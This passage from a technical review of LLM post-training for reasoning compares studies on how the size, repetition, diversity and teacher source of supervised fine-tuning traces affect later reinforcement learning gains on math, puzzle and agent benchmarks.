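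The curves fit well on average, missing held-out measurements by about 0.9 points, but some extrapolate a long way. For one student trained on easy problems, $C$ was 135 and $B$ was 0.4, so RL would need about 212,000 exaFLOPs to reach 95 per cent of the headroom, about 150 times the compute of the longest SFT run in the study.

The ceilings in *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* also changed in the May 2026 version, for which RL ran longer, according to the paper's code repository. The ceiling after one pass over 1,000 traces rose from 72.6 to 77.3, while the highest ceiling for the largest set fell from 85.7 to 84.0, so differences of a point or two between ceilings mean little.

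### Larger sets gave higher ceilings

The table gives the highest ceiling that any checkpoint reached for each set size. The validation loss is the lowest imitation loss on 199 held-out traces during SFT.

| Distinct traces | Lowest validation loss | Highest ceiling | Checkpoints tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.51 | 77.3 | 5 |
| 102,000 | 0.42 | 79.7 | 5 |
| 220,000 | 0.41 | 82.6 | 3 |
| 440,000 | 0.39 | 82.8 | 3 |
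| 889,000 | 0.37 | 84.0 | 12 |

RL with no SFT started at 46.7 with a headroom of 25.3, for a ceiling of 72.0. (The ceilings that Ding and colleagues list for RL alone and for the 1,000-trace students don't match the sums of their parts, so the figures here use the sums.)

Comparing the highest score from each set favours the largest set, which has 12 noisy estimates, over sets with only three or five. Averages over all checkpoints don't have this problem, and they give the same order: 76.8 for 1,000 traces, 78.2 for 102,000 and 82.3 for 889,000.

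Average headroom was 7.3 points on the largest set, compared with 4.9 on 1,000 traces and 3.6 on 102,000. These averages mix checkpoints at different stages of SFT, so comparing students with nearly equal accuracy before RL is more informative.

| Distinct traces | Passes | SFT compute (exaFLOPs) | Accuracy before RL | Headroom | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 | 2.3 | 74.1 | 2.5 | 76.6 |
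| 102,000 | 3.6 | 69.3 | 74.5 | 3.0 | 77.6 |
| 889,000 | 1 | 174.6 | 74.1 | 6.9 | 81.0 |

The student trained on 1,000 traces reached the same accuracy after SFT with about one seventy-fifth of the compute, but it ended up more than four points behind after RL. A developer who looked only at accuracy after SFT would therefore choose the student that does worse after RL.

The lowest validation loss had a correlation of −0.92 with the highest ceiling, and it ranked the five sizes in the table perfectly. A developer could use it to choose between datasets without running RL, although a handful of datasets from similar sources is limited evidence for a general rule.

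### When to switch to RL

Ding and colleagues recommend starting RL once the validation loss has levelled off, which they define as within 2 per cent of its minimum. On the largest set, a student that switched to RL after 720 steps, less than half a pass through the data, had a ceiling of 80.7. A student that switched after 7,200 steps, about four passes, had a ceiling of 84.0.

The case for waiting is weaker than this pair suggests. The student that switched to RL even earlier, after 360 steps, had a ceiling of 82.5, only 1.5 points below the best. Waiting matters more when RL compute is limited. On the fitted curves, the 360-step student scores 75.9 after 10 exaFLOPs of RL, and the 7,200-step student scores 79.4.

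Delaying RL also takes a lot of compute. The 7,200 steps of SFT used 698 exaFLOPs, about seven times the compute RL then needed to reach nearly all of its gain. SFT usually takes less compute than RL, but here it made several passes over 889,000 long traces.

The team repeated the test with a larger student, Qwen2.5-14B, and 55,000 traces. This time they reported the best accuracy reached within 200 RL steps instead of an extrapolated ceiling. RL alone raised the student's accuracy from 59.8 to 74.5. After 172 SFT steps, RL raised it from 75.7 to 78.8. After 1,720 SFT steps, RL raised it from 78.6 to 79.8, so ten times as much SFT improved the best accuracy by one point.

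A weaker student depended far more on the number of traces. Llama3.2-3B solved 2.1 per cent of the problems before any training and 3.0 per cent after 200 steps of RL alone. At its initial success rate, at most about 16 per cent of its groups of eight rollouts would contain both correct and incorrect answers. SFT followed by RL brought it to 25.0 per cent with 1,000 traces and 70.4 per cent with 889,000. Nearly all of the gain came from SFT, since RL added only 2.7 points after the largest set and 0.8 after the smallest.

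Longer SFT also helped outside mathematics. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the Qwen2.5-7B student scored 57.0 after RL when it had first taken 10,800 SFT steps, and 51.0 when it had taken 360. Earlier studies found that SFT damages general abilities. Ding and colleagues attribute the difference to the starting model, since those studies used instruction-tuned models and theirs was only pretrained. But Bansal and colleagues also started from pretrained checkpoints, and SFT lowered their students' scores on general benchmarks.

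Ding and colleagues also found that SFT followed by RL performed best on Qwen2.5-7B, ahead of long SFT alone, RL alone, and methods that mix teacher traces into RL, in that order.

### More problems or more answers per problem

In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) varied both the number of problems and the number of solutions per problem. They built seven sets of 36,000 to 2.2 million mathematics and coding traces from DeepSeek-R1, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on each until its accuracy levelled off. The four smallest sets had one solution per problem. The larger sets had more problems and more solutions to each, up to about 383,000 problems with nearly six solutions each.

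They then fitted this equation to the seven results:

$$z=a\log_2 x+b\log_2 y+c,$$

where $z$ is average accuracy on two mathematics competitions and two coding benchmarks, $x$ is the number of distinct problems and $y$ is the number of answers per problem. They rescaled both logarithms to the same spread before fitting. The estimates were 4.8 for $a$ and 2.6 for $b$, so a typical increase in the number of problems went with almost twice the gain of a typical increase in answers.

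The equation fits three coefficients to only seven data points, and the numbers of problems and answers tended to increase together, so their effects are hard to separate. It also describes accuracy after SFT, not after RL. Extra answers did clearly help at the SFT stage. The two largest sets had similar problems, but the largest had almost twice as many answers per problem, and accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 41.3 to 49.3 per cent.

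Liu and colleagues tested whether the advantage lasts by giving the students trained on the fifth and seventh sets the same RL on mathematics problems. The student trained on more traces began 6.6 points ahead on AIME 2024 and finished 1.6 points ahead. They estimate that a score on this 30-problem test, averaged over 64 attempts, has a standard deviation of 0.7 points. The difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of about 1.0 points, so the remaining lead could be partly chance.

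A gap on AIME 2025 was more persistent. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B starts from the same pretrained model but learned from DeepSeek's own selection of traces. The full RL recipe, which also covers coding, raised its score from 39.0 to 53.6 per cent. The student trained on 2.2 million traces rose from 48.4 to 64.8, so its lead grew from 9.4 to 11.2 points. On AIME 2024, its lead shrank from 6.5 to 3.6 points. Better SFT therefore led to a better final model on both tests, although RL sometimes closed part of the gap.

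The heavily trained student could still improve a lot with RL, which raised its pass@k at every $k$ from 8 to 128 on both mathematics and code. On AIME 2025 the gain shrank from 8.3 points at $k=8$ to 1.2 at $k=128$, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the small range of possible answers. On the newer of the two coding benchmarks, the gain was still 5 points at $k=128$.

### The RL settings change how much room there seems to be

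Liu and colleagues found that the gain from RL depended heavily on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the student's rollouts are. The sampler divides the model's scores for the next token by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so a temperature below 1 raises the probability of the most likely tokens. For example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.6 changes the probabilities of three tokens from 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 to 0.61, 0.19 and 0.19, and reduces the entropy from 1.04 to 0.94 nats.

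Starting from the same student each time, they trained with three temperatures. The scores below follow the second of four RL stages on mathematics.

| Temperature during RL | Entropy during RL | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | – | 62.0 | 48.4 |
| 0.6 | starts near 0.15, stays below 0.2 | 64.6 | 52.4 |
| 0.85 | rises from 0.26 to 0.38 | 67.6 | 56.8 |
| 1.0 | falls from 0.4 to 0.22 | 65.3 | 56.7 |

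The gain on AIME 2024 was more than twice as large at the best temperature as at the lowest. Liu and colleagues suggest choosing a temperature that keeps entropy near 0.3. The student explored too little at a temperature of 0.6. At 1.0 it made more mistakes at first, and Liu and colleagues suspect that the low rewards then pushed it towards safer, less varied answers.

The duration of RL also matters. In the first stage, which capped rollouts at about 8,000 tokens, the student's accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 48.4 to 44.6 per cent, and its answers shortened from over 5,000 tokens to about 4,000. Stopping there would have suggested that SFT had left nothing for RL to improve. After the next stage, with a 16,000-token cap, accuracy reached 56.7 per cent, compared with 51.8 when Liu and colleagues skipped the first stage. They think R1's traces were too long and complex for a small model to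 reproduce, and that the first stage taught it to reason more concisely.

Ding and colleagues' results depend on the RL method in the same way. In one comparison, plain GRPO collapsed when it started from a student trained to saturation on the largest set, while a version that skips groups whose answers are all right or all wrong raised the same student from 76.9 to 78.1. They estimated that student's ceiling at 83.1 with further changes to the RL method and different RL problems. Headroom therefore depends on both the checkpoint and the RL recipe, and a weak recipe can make a good checkpoint look as if it has no room to improve.

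### Dividing one dataset between SFT and RL

In *SPEAR*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2026) asked what share of a fixed dataset should go to SFT. Their RL reward adds partial credit to the usual check of the final answer. This credit is higher when the mathematical expressions extracted from the student's reasoning match those in a teacher's solution and appear in the same order.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the teacher. They used SFT on a share of the problems, which they raised in steps of 10 per cent, and RL on the rest. Accuracy rose with a little SFT, peaked when the share was 30 per cent, and then declined. They think too much SFT makes the student overfit to the teacher's answers and explore less.

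The design can't show whether SFT harmed exploration, because every problem given to SFT is taken from RL. Raising the SFT share from 30 to 60 per cent increases its problems from 2,250 to 4,500 and cuts RL's from 5,250 to 3,000. Accuracy could fall because SFT harmed exploration, because RL had too little to train on, or both.

Performance can peak at an intermediate share of SFT data even if SFT never harms RL. Suppose that using a share $s$ of the data for SFT adds $6\sqrt{s}$ points and using the rest for RL adds $9\sqrt{1-s}$, so that each stage has diminishing returns and neither affects the other. The total gain is 9.0 points with no SFT, 10.8 at 30 per cent, 10.3 at 60 per cent and 8.5 at 90 per cent. The best share in this example is about the same as for the real student.

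A cleaner test would keep the RL problems and the number of RL steps fixed while varying the SFT data. *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* also divides a fixed budget, so it has the same confound.

The 30 per cent figure also comes from a setting that favours a small cold start. Qwen3-4B already scored 67.4 per cent on MATH without further training. The RL reward also carried information from the teacher, so the student could learn from the teacher's reasoning without imitating it. The MATH test set used here has 500 problems, so one percentage point is five problems and neighbouring shares are hard to tell apart.

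### Does "less is more" hold after RL?

A small set of traces can provide much of the gain. With Qwen2.5-7B, the first 1,000 traces raised the ceiling by 5.3 points over RL alone, and the next 888,000 raised it by another 6.7. A small set is a sensible choice if traces or compute are scarce and the student already knows a good deal of mathematics.

"Less is more" does not hold for the best final model in either large experiment. The largest set of traces gave the highest ceiling in Ding and colleagues' experiment and the highest scores, both before and after RL, in Liu and colleagues'. The claim fails most clearly for Llama3.2-3B, which was still 45 points behind after training on 1,000 traces. It started with too little mathematical ability for 1,000 demonstrations to make up the difference.

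These experiments do not test whether a developer should keep every trace. The 1,000-trace set differs from the larger ones in how its traces were selected as well as in size, and its traces average 9,884 tokens, compared with about 3,700 in the 889,000-trace set. Adding traces that demonstrate the wrong behaviour can make a set worse. *ASTER* (2026), a study of models that call tools while they reason, describes a set of 45,000 traces sorted by the number of tool calls. Students that imitated only the traces with nine or more calls did better after the same RL than students that imitated the full set, and kept higher entropy throughout RL. Students that imitated only traces with at most one call did worst.

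### New traces and repeated passes

Ding and colleagues advise developers to run SFT to saturation, while Kang and colleagues, as well as Aphale and Liu, found that longer SFT can harm RL. Much of the conflict comes from not distinguishing extra passes over the same traces from extra distinct traces. Both lengthen training, but they affect the student differently.

Ding and colleagues' figures allow a comparison, which they don't make themselves, between a student trained on 102,000 traces and one trained on 889,000. Both were trained with the same batch size and learning rate, and their traces had nearly equal average length. After any given number of steps, both students had processed the same number of traces, counting repeats. After 1,800 steps, the first had seen each of its traces nine times and the second about once.

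| SFT steps | Accuracy before RL, 102,000 traces | Accuracy before RL, 889,000 traces | Ceiling, 102,000 traces | Ceiling, 889,000 traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360 | 72.2 | 69.2 | 76.9 | 82.5 |
| 720 | 74.5 | 71.9 | 77.6 | 80.7 |
| 1,080 | 74.8 | 73.0 | 79.7 | 80.1 |
| 1,440 | 75.7 | 73.3 | 77.5 | 80.3 |
| 1,800 | 75.5 | 74.1 | 79.3 | 81.0 |

In all five rows, the student that repeated its traces was more accurate before RL, by an average of 2.2 points, but had a lower ceiling, by an average of 2.7 points. Repetition may not be the whole cause, because the gap was widest after 360 steps, when the student had made fewer than two passes through the smaller set. The two sets may also contain different problems.

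The effect of more passes depended on the number of traces. Between the first and fourth passes over 1,000 traces, accuracy before RL rose from 68.6 to 74.1, but headroom fell from 8.7 to 2.5 and the ceiling fell from 77.3 to 76.6. Over the same passes through 889,000 traces, accuracy before RL rose from 74.1 to 77.3, headroom changed little, from 6.9 to 6.7, and the ceiling rose from 81.0 to 84.0.

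A likely reason is that a student can memorise a small set of traces but not a large one. Repeated passes over one trace make alternatives to it less likely. But if many traces reach similar points, and some continue by substituting while others continue by squaring, the student gets the lowest loss by keeping both steps likely, and RL can then sample both. This also fits the coverage theorem of Chen, Huang and colleagues, which gives a stronger guarantee with more traces. Ding and colleagues didn't measure the variety of their students' solutions, so their experiment doesn't test this explanation.

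Too many passes over even a fairly large set of traces can reduce headroom. Ding and colleagues continued SFT on 102,000 easy problems for 6,120 steps, about 31 passes, until the validation loss was at least 10 per cent above its minimum. Headroom then collapsed and the ceiling dropped quickly. The 32-pass student in *When RL Fails after SFT* also lost headroom. The agreement is more convincing because the two experiments used different students and RL methods.

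By contrast, Kang and colleagues usually got better final accuracy from two passes over half of their traces than from one pass over all of them. They compared two passes with one, whereas the table above compares nine with one. A second pass over a trace may be worth more than a new trace, and a ninth clearly worth less, but no one has varied both the number of traces and the number of passes across a wide range with the same student and the same RL.

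### Why there is no single best number of traces

Neither large experiment found a point where more distinct traces began to hurt. The largest set gave the best result in both, so any optimum lies beyond 889,000 traces for Ding and colleagues' student and beyond 2.2 million for Liu and colleagues'. The experiments do show diminishing returns. Doubling the set from 220,000 to 440,000 traces raised the highest ceiling by 0.2 points and doubling it again added 1.2, but both gains were within the uncertainty of the fits.

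How many traces to use therefore depends on the student and the budget. Llama3.2-3B gained 14 points before RL when its set grew from 102,000 to 889,000 traces, while Qwen2.5-7B gained about two at most. Unlimited RL narrows the differences between starting points and a short run preserves them, so the same two sets can give similar results in one experiment and very different results in another. Ding and colleagues limit their conclusions to mathematics with traces in DeepSeek-R1's style.

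Sets with the same number of traces can also contain very different amounts of text. In Ding and colleagues' experiments, 102,000 traces for hard problems averaged 8,532 tokens each, nearly four times the average of 2,253 for the same number of traces for easy problems. The hard set's best ceiling was 82.8, equal to the best from 440,000 traces of mixed difficulty. Its other four ceilings ranged from 77.8 to 80.3, so the 82.8 may be partly due to a lucky fit. On average, accuracy before RL was 1.9 points higher with the hard set than with the easy set, and the headroom was about the same.

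## Experiments on which traces to imitate

A teacher can usually write far more correct solutions than a developer can practically use in SFT, so the developer has to discard some. The simplest rule is to keep any trace with the right answer, but 50,000 correct traces might nearly all use the same approach, or they might use many different ones. Several groups have therefore kept the number of traces fixed and varied their content.

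### Measuring the route a trace takes

Zhang, Wu and Li call the sequence of reasoning steps in a correct solution its route. To compare routes across millions of traces, they wrote a program that uses fixed rules, not a language model, to turn each trace into a list of numbers called a fingerprint.

The program cuts a trace into steps at blank lines, sentence ends and linking words, and labels each step, for example as setup, computation, verification, backtracking or exploration. The fingerprint records how often each label occurs, which labels follow which, and where the reasoning branches off or turns back. The distance between two fingerprints measures how much the reasoning in the two traces differs.

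Suppose one trace for the nested-root problem squares twice and tests the roots. Its steps are labeled setup, computation, computation, verification and conclusion. Another trace tries a graph, gives up and then squares, with the labels setup, exploration, backtracking, computation and conclusion. If the fingerprint held only the share of steps with each label, four shares would differ by 0.2, and the distance would be $\sqrt{4\times0.2^2}=0.4$.

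A trace that used the substitution could have labels identical to those of the one that squared twice, so the distance between them would be zero. The fingerprint therefore mainly captures how the reasoning proceeds and can miss a change of mathematical method. For OMEGA, a mathematics benchmark, Zhang and colleagues added a label for the main strategy, such as substitution or case split.

They then choose two sets of equal size from the same pool. For the diverse set, they cluster traces with similar fingerprints and give each cluster a quota proportional to its size. Within each cluster, they start with the trace nearest the centre, then repeatedly add the trace farthest from those already chosen. For the similar set, they take the traces nearest the centre of the whole pool.

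For example, a cluster might have five traces at positions 0, 1, 2, 9 and 10 on a line, with a quota of three. The average position is 4.4, so the diverse method starts with 2, then adds 10, then 0. The three traces nearest the average are 2, 1 and 0.

### Diverse routes against similar ones

In the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained OLMo3-7B on 50,000 traces for puzzles from RLVE, a collection of puzzle generators, called environments, with built-in checkers. Both students then had the same RL. On 321 environments that SFT had not included, the diverse student's pass@8 was 16.9 points higher than the other student's. Both students practised those environments during RL, so the result shows which student was better prepared to learn new kinds of puzzle, not how well either solves kinds it has not trained on.

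Given eight attempts per question, the diverse student solved 1,133 questions that the similar student missed, and missed 53 that the similar student solved. These counts imply that the diverse student solved about 2,300 of the 5,682 questions, including nearly all of the roughly 1,220 that the similar student solved.

The advantage also extended to problems harder than those in training. In a separate run with Qwen3-4B, the SFT traces covered difficulty levels 1 to 5, RL used problems up to level 10, and the test went up to level 15. The diverse student's coverage was 3.4 to 10.4 points higher at all fifteen levels.

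Different routes may not be the only cause, because the two sets also contain different problems. In one pair of 50,000-trace sets, 10,482 problems had at least two solutions in the similar set and 5,910 did in the diverse set, so the diverse set may have covered more kinds of puzzle. Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes onto targets, is a better test because every trace comes from the same game. The student trained on diverse Sokoban traces solved 53.6 per cent of boards within 64 attempts, compared with 31.4 per cent for the student trained on similar ones.

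Zhang and colleagues suggest that imitating diverse routes helps because it gives RL more groups of answers that mix right and wrong. Before RL, they sampled eight answers to each of 64 mathematics problems from two OLMo3-7B students, one trained on diverse routes and the other on similar ones. The student trained on diverse routes had slightly lower average accuracy but gave both right and wrong answers on 54.7 per cent of the problems, compared with 46.9 per cent for the other student. The figure for the original model, before any SFT, was 51.6 per cent.

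On 64 problems, those shares are 35, 30 and 33, so the evidence is weak, although the puzzle students showed the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues haven't tested whether mixed groups cause the later gains. They propose testing this by filtering the RL problems so that both students get equal numbers of mixed groups.

They also tested whether the benefit depends on having several teachers. They used one model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, to write all the candidate traces, then selected diverse and similar sets of 10,000, 25,000 and 50,000 traces. After RL, students trained on the diverse sets had a mean pass@8 over ten mathematics competitions that was 3.4 to 6.2 points higher than that of students trained on the similar sets. A single teacher's traces can therefore vary enough for the choice among them to matter.

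The similar set is an extreme that no developer would choose on purpose, so a comparison with ordinary selection methods is more useful. On three public collections of traces, Zhang and colleagues compared their selector with random choice and with methods based on text embeddings, word overlap and approximate gradients, among others. Their selector always gave the highest average score after RL, but its lead was only 1.2 to 10.8 per cent of the other method's score, or 0.6 to 5.4 points if that score was 50. The selector took about three hours to process 2.1 million traces on one ordinary computing node, while the embedding and gradient methods used 64 to 232 GPU-hours.

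Diverse selection sometimes did worse. With one of the collections, the diverse student solved 1.75 per cent of a set of logic puzzles within four attempts, while the similar student solved 6 per cent. The main comparisons used only one training run per condition, so chance could explain some of the smaller gaps, though it is unlikely to explain those of 17 or 22 points.

### Several solutions to the same problem

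A developer can also increase variety by including several solutions to each problem. Ju, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Path Divergence*, first checked how much variety extra solutions add. They had a language model compare the solutions to 1,600 mathematics problems, each with at least ten solutions. For 58 per cent of the problems, it judged that every solution followed essentially the same strategy.

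They then compared two sets of 300 traces. One had a single randomly chosen solution for each of 300 problems, and the other had three solutions, chosen to differ, for each of 100 problems. To measure how much two solutions differed, they had a language model summarise each one in three to five steps. They then matched each step of the shorter summary to the closest step of the longer one and averaged the distances.

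After the same RL, the Qwen3-4B student trained on three solutions per problem scored higher at every number of attempts. Its pass@16 was 36.7% against 32.5% on AIME 2024, and 82.1% against 79.1% on the hardest problems in MATH-500. These gaps amount to about one AIME problem and four MATH-500 problems.

Ju and colleagues had also chosen the 100 problems for having varied solutions, and tests without RL suggest that this choice mattered more than the choice of solutions. Compared with picking both at random, using their method to choose only the problems added 1.1 points to pass@16, and using it to choose only the solutions added 0.2. Three random solutions to each of 100 random problems did no better than one solution to each of 300.

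Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Reasoning Paths Matter*, varied only the solutions to a fixed set of problems. Their method, EquivAug, converts a solution into formulas, rewrites the formulas by rules that preserve the answer, checks the result with a solver and has a language model turn it back into prose. For example, if three boxes each hold four red pens and five blue ones, one solution might compute 3 × (4 + 5) and another 3 × 4 + 3 × 5. For logic problems, they reorder or rephrase the premises so that an automatic theorem prover finds a different proof.

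They compared the rewritten solutions with the benchmark's own solutions, with correct samples from a fine-tuned model, and with paraphrases that change the wording but keep the steps. FOLIO, a logic benchmark, provides only the labels true, false or uncertain as solutions. The table gives accuracy after RL.

| Student and benchmark | Benchmark's solutions | Model's samples | Paraphrases | Rewritten steps |
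|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 76.87 | 74.37 | 74.52 | 76.95 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K | 83.00 | 80.66 | 82.90 | 83.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 72.47 | 71.87 | 75.20 | 76.35 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, FOLIO | 64.08 | 64.97 | 62.56 | 65.41 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, FOLIO | 75.61 | 68.97 | 72.51 | 78.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, FOLIO | 73.39 | 74.28 | 75.17 | 75.61 |

Rewriting gave the best result in all six rows, but for the Qwen students on GSM8K it beat the benchmark's own solutions by 0.08 and 0.09 points, about one question out of 1,319. The results vary by more than this. In another experiment by Liu and colleagues, the smallest student, again with up to five solutions per problem, had the same accuracy before RL as in the main table but scored 75.06 after RL, 1.9 points lower than in the table.

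The reported rank correlation between the variety of a student's answers before RL and its accuracy afterwards averages 0.77. Each correlation in that average covers only four methods, so the evidence is weak. Variety predicted accuracy poorly for Qwen2.5-3B on FOLIO, because the student that had imitated only labels, without reasoning, finished second.

The smallest student scored highest on GSM8K with a limit of five solutions per problem and lowest with a limit of 20, out of four limits tested. Applying several rewriting rules in succession also lowered accuracy, which Liu and colleagues attribute to unnatural reasoning.

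### One teacher or twelve

Using several teachers is another way to get varied traces. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on equal numbers of puzzle traces from one teacher or from twelve, then trained both students on mathematics with the same RL. With traces from 16 puzzle environments, pass@1 on MATH-500 was 34.1 per cent with one teacher and 65.1 per cent with twelve.

The students' pass@64 on the same test was much closer, at 81 and 83 per cent. Both could solve nearly the same problems, and the twelve-teacher student's advantage was mostly that it solved them more reliably. Pass@64 differed more on other tests, such as the Enigmata logic puzzles, where using twelve teachers added about 18 points after RL on puzzles.

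To check whether twelve teachers help only because the student sees more solutions to each problem, Zhang and colleagues gave a smaller student, Qwen3-1.7B, twelve solutions per problem from either twelve teachers or one. After RL on Enigmata, the student with twelve teachers solved 35.2 per cent of 125 puzzles within 64 attempts, compared with 28.0 per cent for the student with one teacher and 12.8 per cent for RL without SFT.

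The design can't separate the effect of the number of teachers from the effect of which teachers were used. The single teacher was always DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, and each larger group added more models in a fixed order. If that model's traces suited the students badly, any second teacher would have helped. Adding teachers also didn't always improve results. In one series with Qwen3-1.7B, mean pass@1 on mathematics after RL was 30.4 per cent with two teachers and 21.5 per cent with five.

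*TelecomGPT-R1* (2026) makes a similar comparison for a model that answers questions about telecommunications. Before RL, the student that imitated one general-purpose teacher scored 72 per cent on mathematical questions and 59 per cent on network logs, while the student that imitated several teachers scored 68 and 42. After 100 steps of RL, the multi-teacher student led with 75.0 on both tests, compared with 65.2 and 72.9 for the single-teacher student. But the developers had also matched the multi-teacher traces to the source material, so the number of teachers wasn't the only difference.

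### Tool calls and backtracking

Variety matters, but some kinds of step may also be worth showing more often than others. In *ASTER*, the student writes and runs Python code as a tool while solving mathematics problems. During RL, models trained this way often come to reason at length in words and run code only at the end to check the answer.

In the comparison described earlier, a single teacher, GPT-OSS-20B, wrote all 45,000 traces. The student that imitated only the 4,000 traces with nine or more calls performed best after RL. The student that imitated the 37,000 traces with at most five calls finished between the one that imitated all the traces and the one that imitated the 22,000 with at most one call.

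The student trained on the small set also got much less SFT. Each student made six passes over its traces in batches of 128, so the 4,000-trace student had about 190 updates and the full-set student about 2,100. But the amount of SFT can't explain the whole ranking, because the 22,000-trace student had about half as many updates as the full-set student and did worse. The number of tool calls is a better explanation, although traces with many calls may also come from harder problems.

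The full training recipe, which starts from the 4,000 traces, lowered accuracy sharply before RL raised it. Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 scored 72.7 per cent on AIME 2025 without tools. It scored 54.6 after SFT and 85.0 after RL. During SFT the student was learning a new way of working that RL could then improve. For the video models described earlier, a drop after SFT was a bad sign.

Students that imitated two public sets of tool-using traces did no better after RL than a student that had skipped SFT. Most traces in these sets contained only one or two tool calls.

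*How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) controlled the content of the traces more tightly by generating them with search programs instead of a language model. A trace with no backtracks goes straight to the solution, while one with five takes five wrong turns and returns to an earlier step after each. The student, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, imitated traces with a set number of backtracks and then was trained with RL on the same kind of puzzle.

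The puzzles were Arc 1D (find the rule that changes one row of numbers into another), Countdown (combine given numbers to reach a target) and Sudoku. The figures are percentages of puzzles solved.

| Puzzle | Student before training | After RL, no backtracks in the traces | Best number of backtracks | After RL, best number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arc 1D | 1.8 | 90.8 | 0 | 90.8 |
| Countdown | 0.4 | 38.9 | 1 | 69.7 |
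| Sudoku | 0.0 | 14.4 | 5 | 28.9 |

On Sudoku, RL without SFT only taught the student to use the right answer format, and training broke down with traces that had one or ten backtracks. Cai and colleagues conclude that harder problems need more backtracking in the traces. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from one small student and three kinds of puzzle, which differ in more than difficulty.

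Cai and colleagues also tested whether the answers in the traces need to be right. On Countdown, one group of students imitated QwQ-32B traces that ended in right answers, and another imitated traces that ended in wrong ones. The two groups' rewards converged during RL, and both finished slightly ahead of RL without SFT. But when they paired each puzzle with the search trace for a different puzzle, the students solved none after RL.

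### Does a stronger teacher make a worse student?

Stronger teachers sometimes produce weaker students. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) compared students trained on different teachers' answers to the same prompts. Kimi-K3, the strongest teacher, scored 27.0 on the benchmark, but its student scored 19.7, the lowest of the students. A mid-ranked teacher's student scored 22.8. A strong teacher may be harder to copy, or it may write in a way that teaches little. Separating these explanations requires changing how a teacher writes without making it weaker.

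In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) compared traces from four teachers, although they trained their students with SFT but not RL. They gave the teachers command-line tasks and kept about 8,100 that all four had solved. They then trained the same two students on each teacher's traces and tested them on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks.

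| Teacher | Teacher's own score (%) | Average turns per trace | Actions that follow a relevant check (%) | Qwen3-8B student (%) | Qwen3-32B student (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 5.6 | 15.5 |
| GLM-5 | 56.2 | 5.4 | 7.3 | 8.6 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5 | 6.7 | 6.5 | 8.6 | 17.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3 | 7.3 | 13.4 | 10.5 | 20.6 |

The strongest teacher's students scored lowest, and the weakest teacher's students scored highest. Claude usually made changes right away, while DeepSeek more often looked at the relevant files first. Yang and colleagues then told Claude to inspect the files before changing anything and collected new traces for the same tasks. The share of Claude's actions that followed a relevant check rose from 2.5 to 6.6 per cent. The larger student's score rose to 19.5 per cent, which closed about four fifths of the gap to DeepSeek's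 student.

The instruction also raised Claude's success rate on the full set of training tasks from 88.7 to 95.4 per cent. The student improved even though its teacher had become stronger, which suggests that the original harm came from Claude's way of working rather than its ability. Longer traces don't explain the improvement either. When Yang and colleagues compared DeepSeek's longest and shortest successful attempts at the same tasks, students trained on the shortest did slightly better.

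Several experiments with RL also change the traces while keeping the teacher the same, so the teacher's ability can't explain why some students did better. These are Zhang and colleagues' test with a single writer, the *ASTER* subsets and Cai and colleagues' search traces. Cai and colleagues' programs solve every puzzle they demonstrate, yet on Countdown and Sudoku their most direct solutions prepared students less well for RL than solutions with mistakes and corrections. These experiments show that a teacher's style can harm or help RL, but not how much the teacher's strength matters, because they don't vary it.

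The comparison of one teacher with twelve doesn't separate the effects of teacher strength and style, because different models write the traces. *TelecomGPT-R1* and *ASTER*'s comparison with the public tool-using traces have the same limitation for the same reason.

A narrow style can also help. *ASTER*'s 4,000 traces all use code frequently, and they prepared the student for RL better than a broader set that contained them. RL could build on the habit of using code. A narrow set probably does harm when it leaves out steps the student needs for exploration, such as checking a file, running a calculation or abandoning a bad approach.

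Teacher strength may still matter in other ways. In *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026), students with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters learned by on-policy distillation from teachers with 8, 14 and 32 billion. After 200 steps, a larger teacher was slightly better for the smallest student, but by 260 steps the smallest teacher had produced the best result for all three students. The students wrote the training text themselves, so narrow teacher traces can't be the cause. Large teachers may instead favour tokens that a small student cannot continue from.

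A direct test would have a strong and a weak teacher each write traces in both a direct style and a checking style, train one student on each of the four sets of traces, and then give all four students the same RL. None of these studies has run this test.

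## Experiments that isolate who wrote the training text

In nearly all the experiments on trace content, the student copied text it didn't write. In RL, the student learns from its own text, but RL also differs from SFT in other ways. SFT gives feedback on every token, while RL usually gives one score per attempt, and only RL learns from failures. Developers also tend to use a lower learning rate for RL. Comparing SFT with RL alone therefore can't show that any difference between them comes from off-policy text.

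### The claim that SFT memorises and RL generalises

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained models on a card game and a visual navigation task, then changed the rules or the appearance of the task. Models trained by SFT seemed to have memorised the training rules, while models trained by RL coped with the changes. But the RL models had already had SFT, which the researchers found was still needed to stabilise the output format. The experiments therefore compared SFT alone with an SFT cold start followed by RL.

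Part of RL's advantage over SFT may come from which problems it trains on. GRPO learns only from problems where some sampled answers are right and others are wrong, so it trains mostly on problems of medium difficulty. In *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026) attribute some of the advantage in vision-language models to this implicit filter, and they filter SFT data to narrow the gap.

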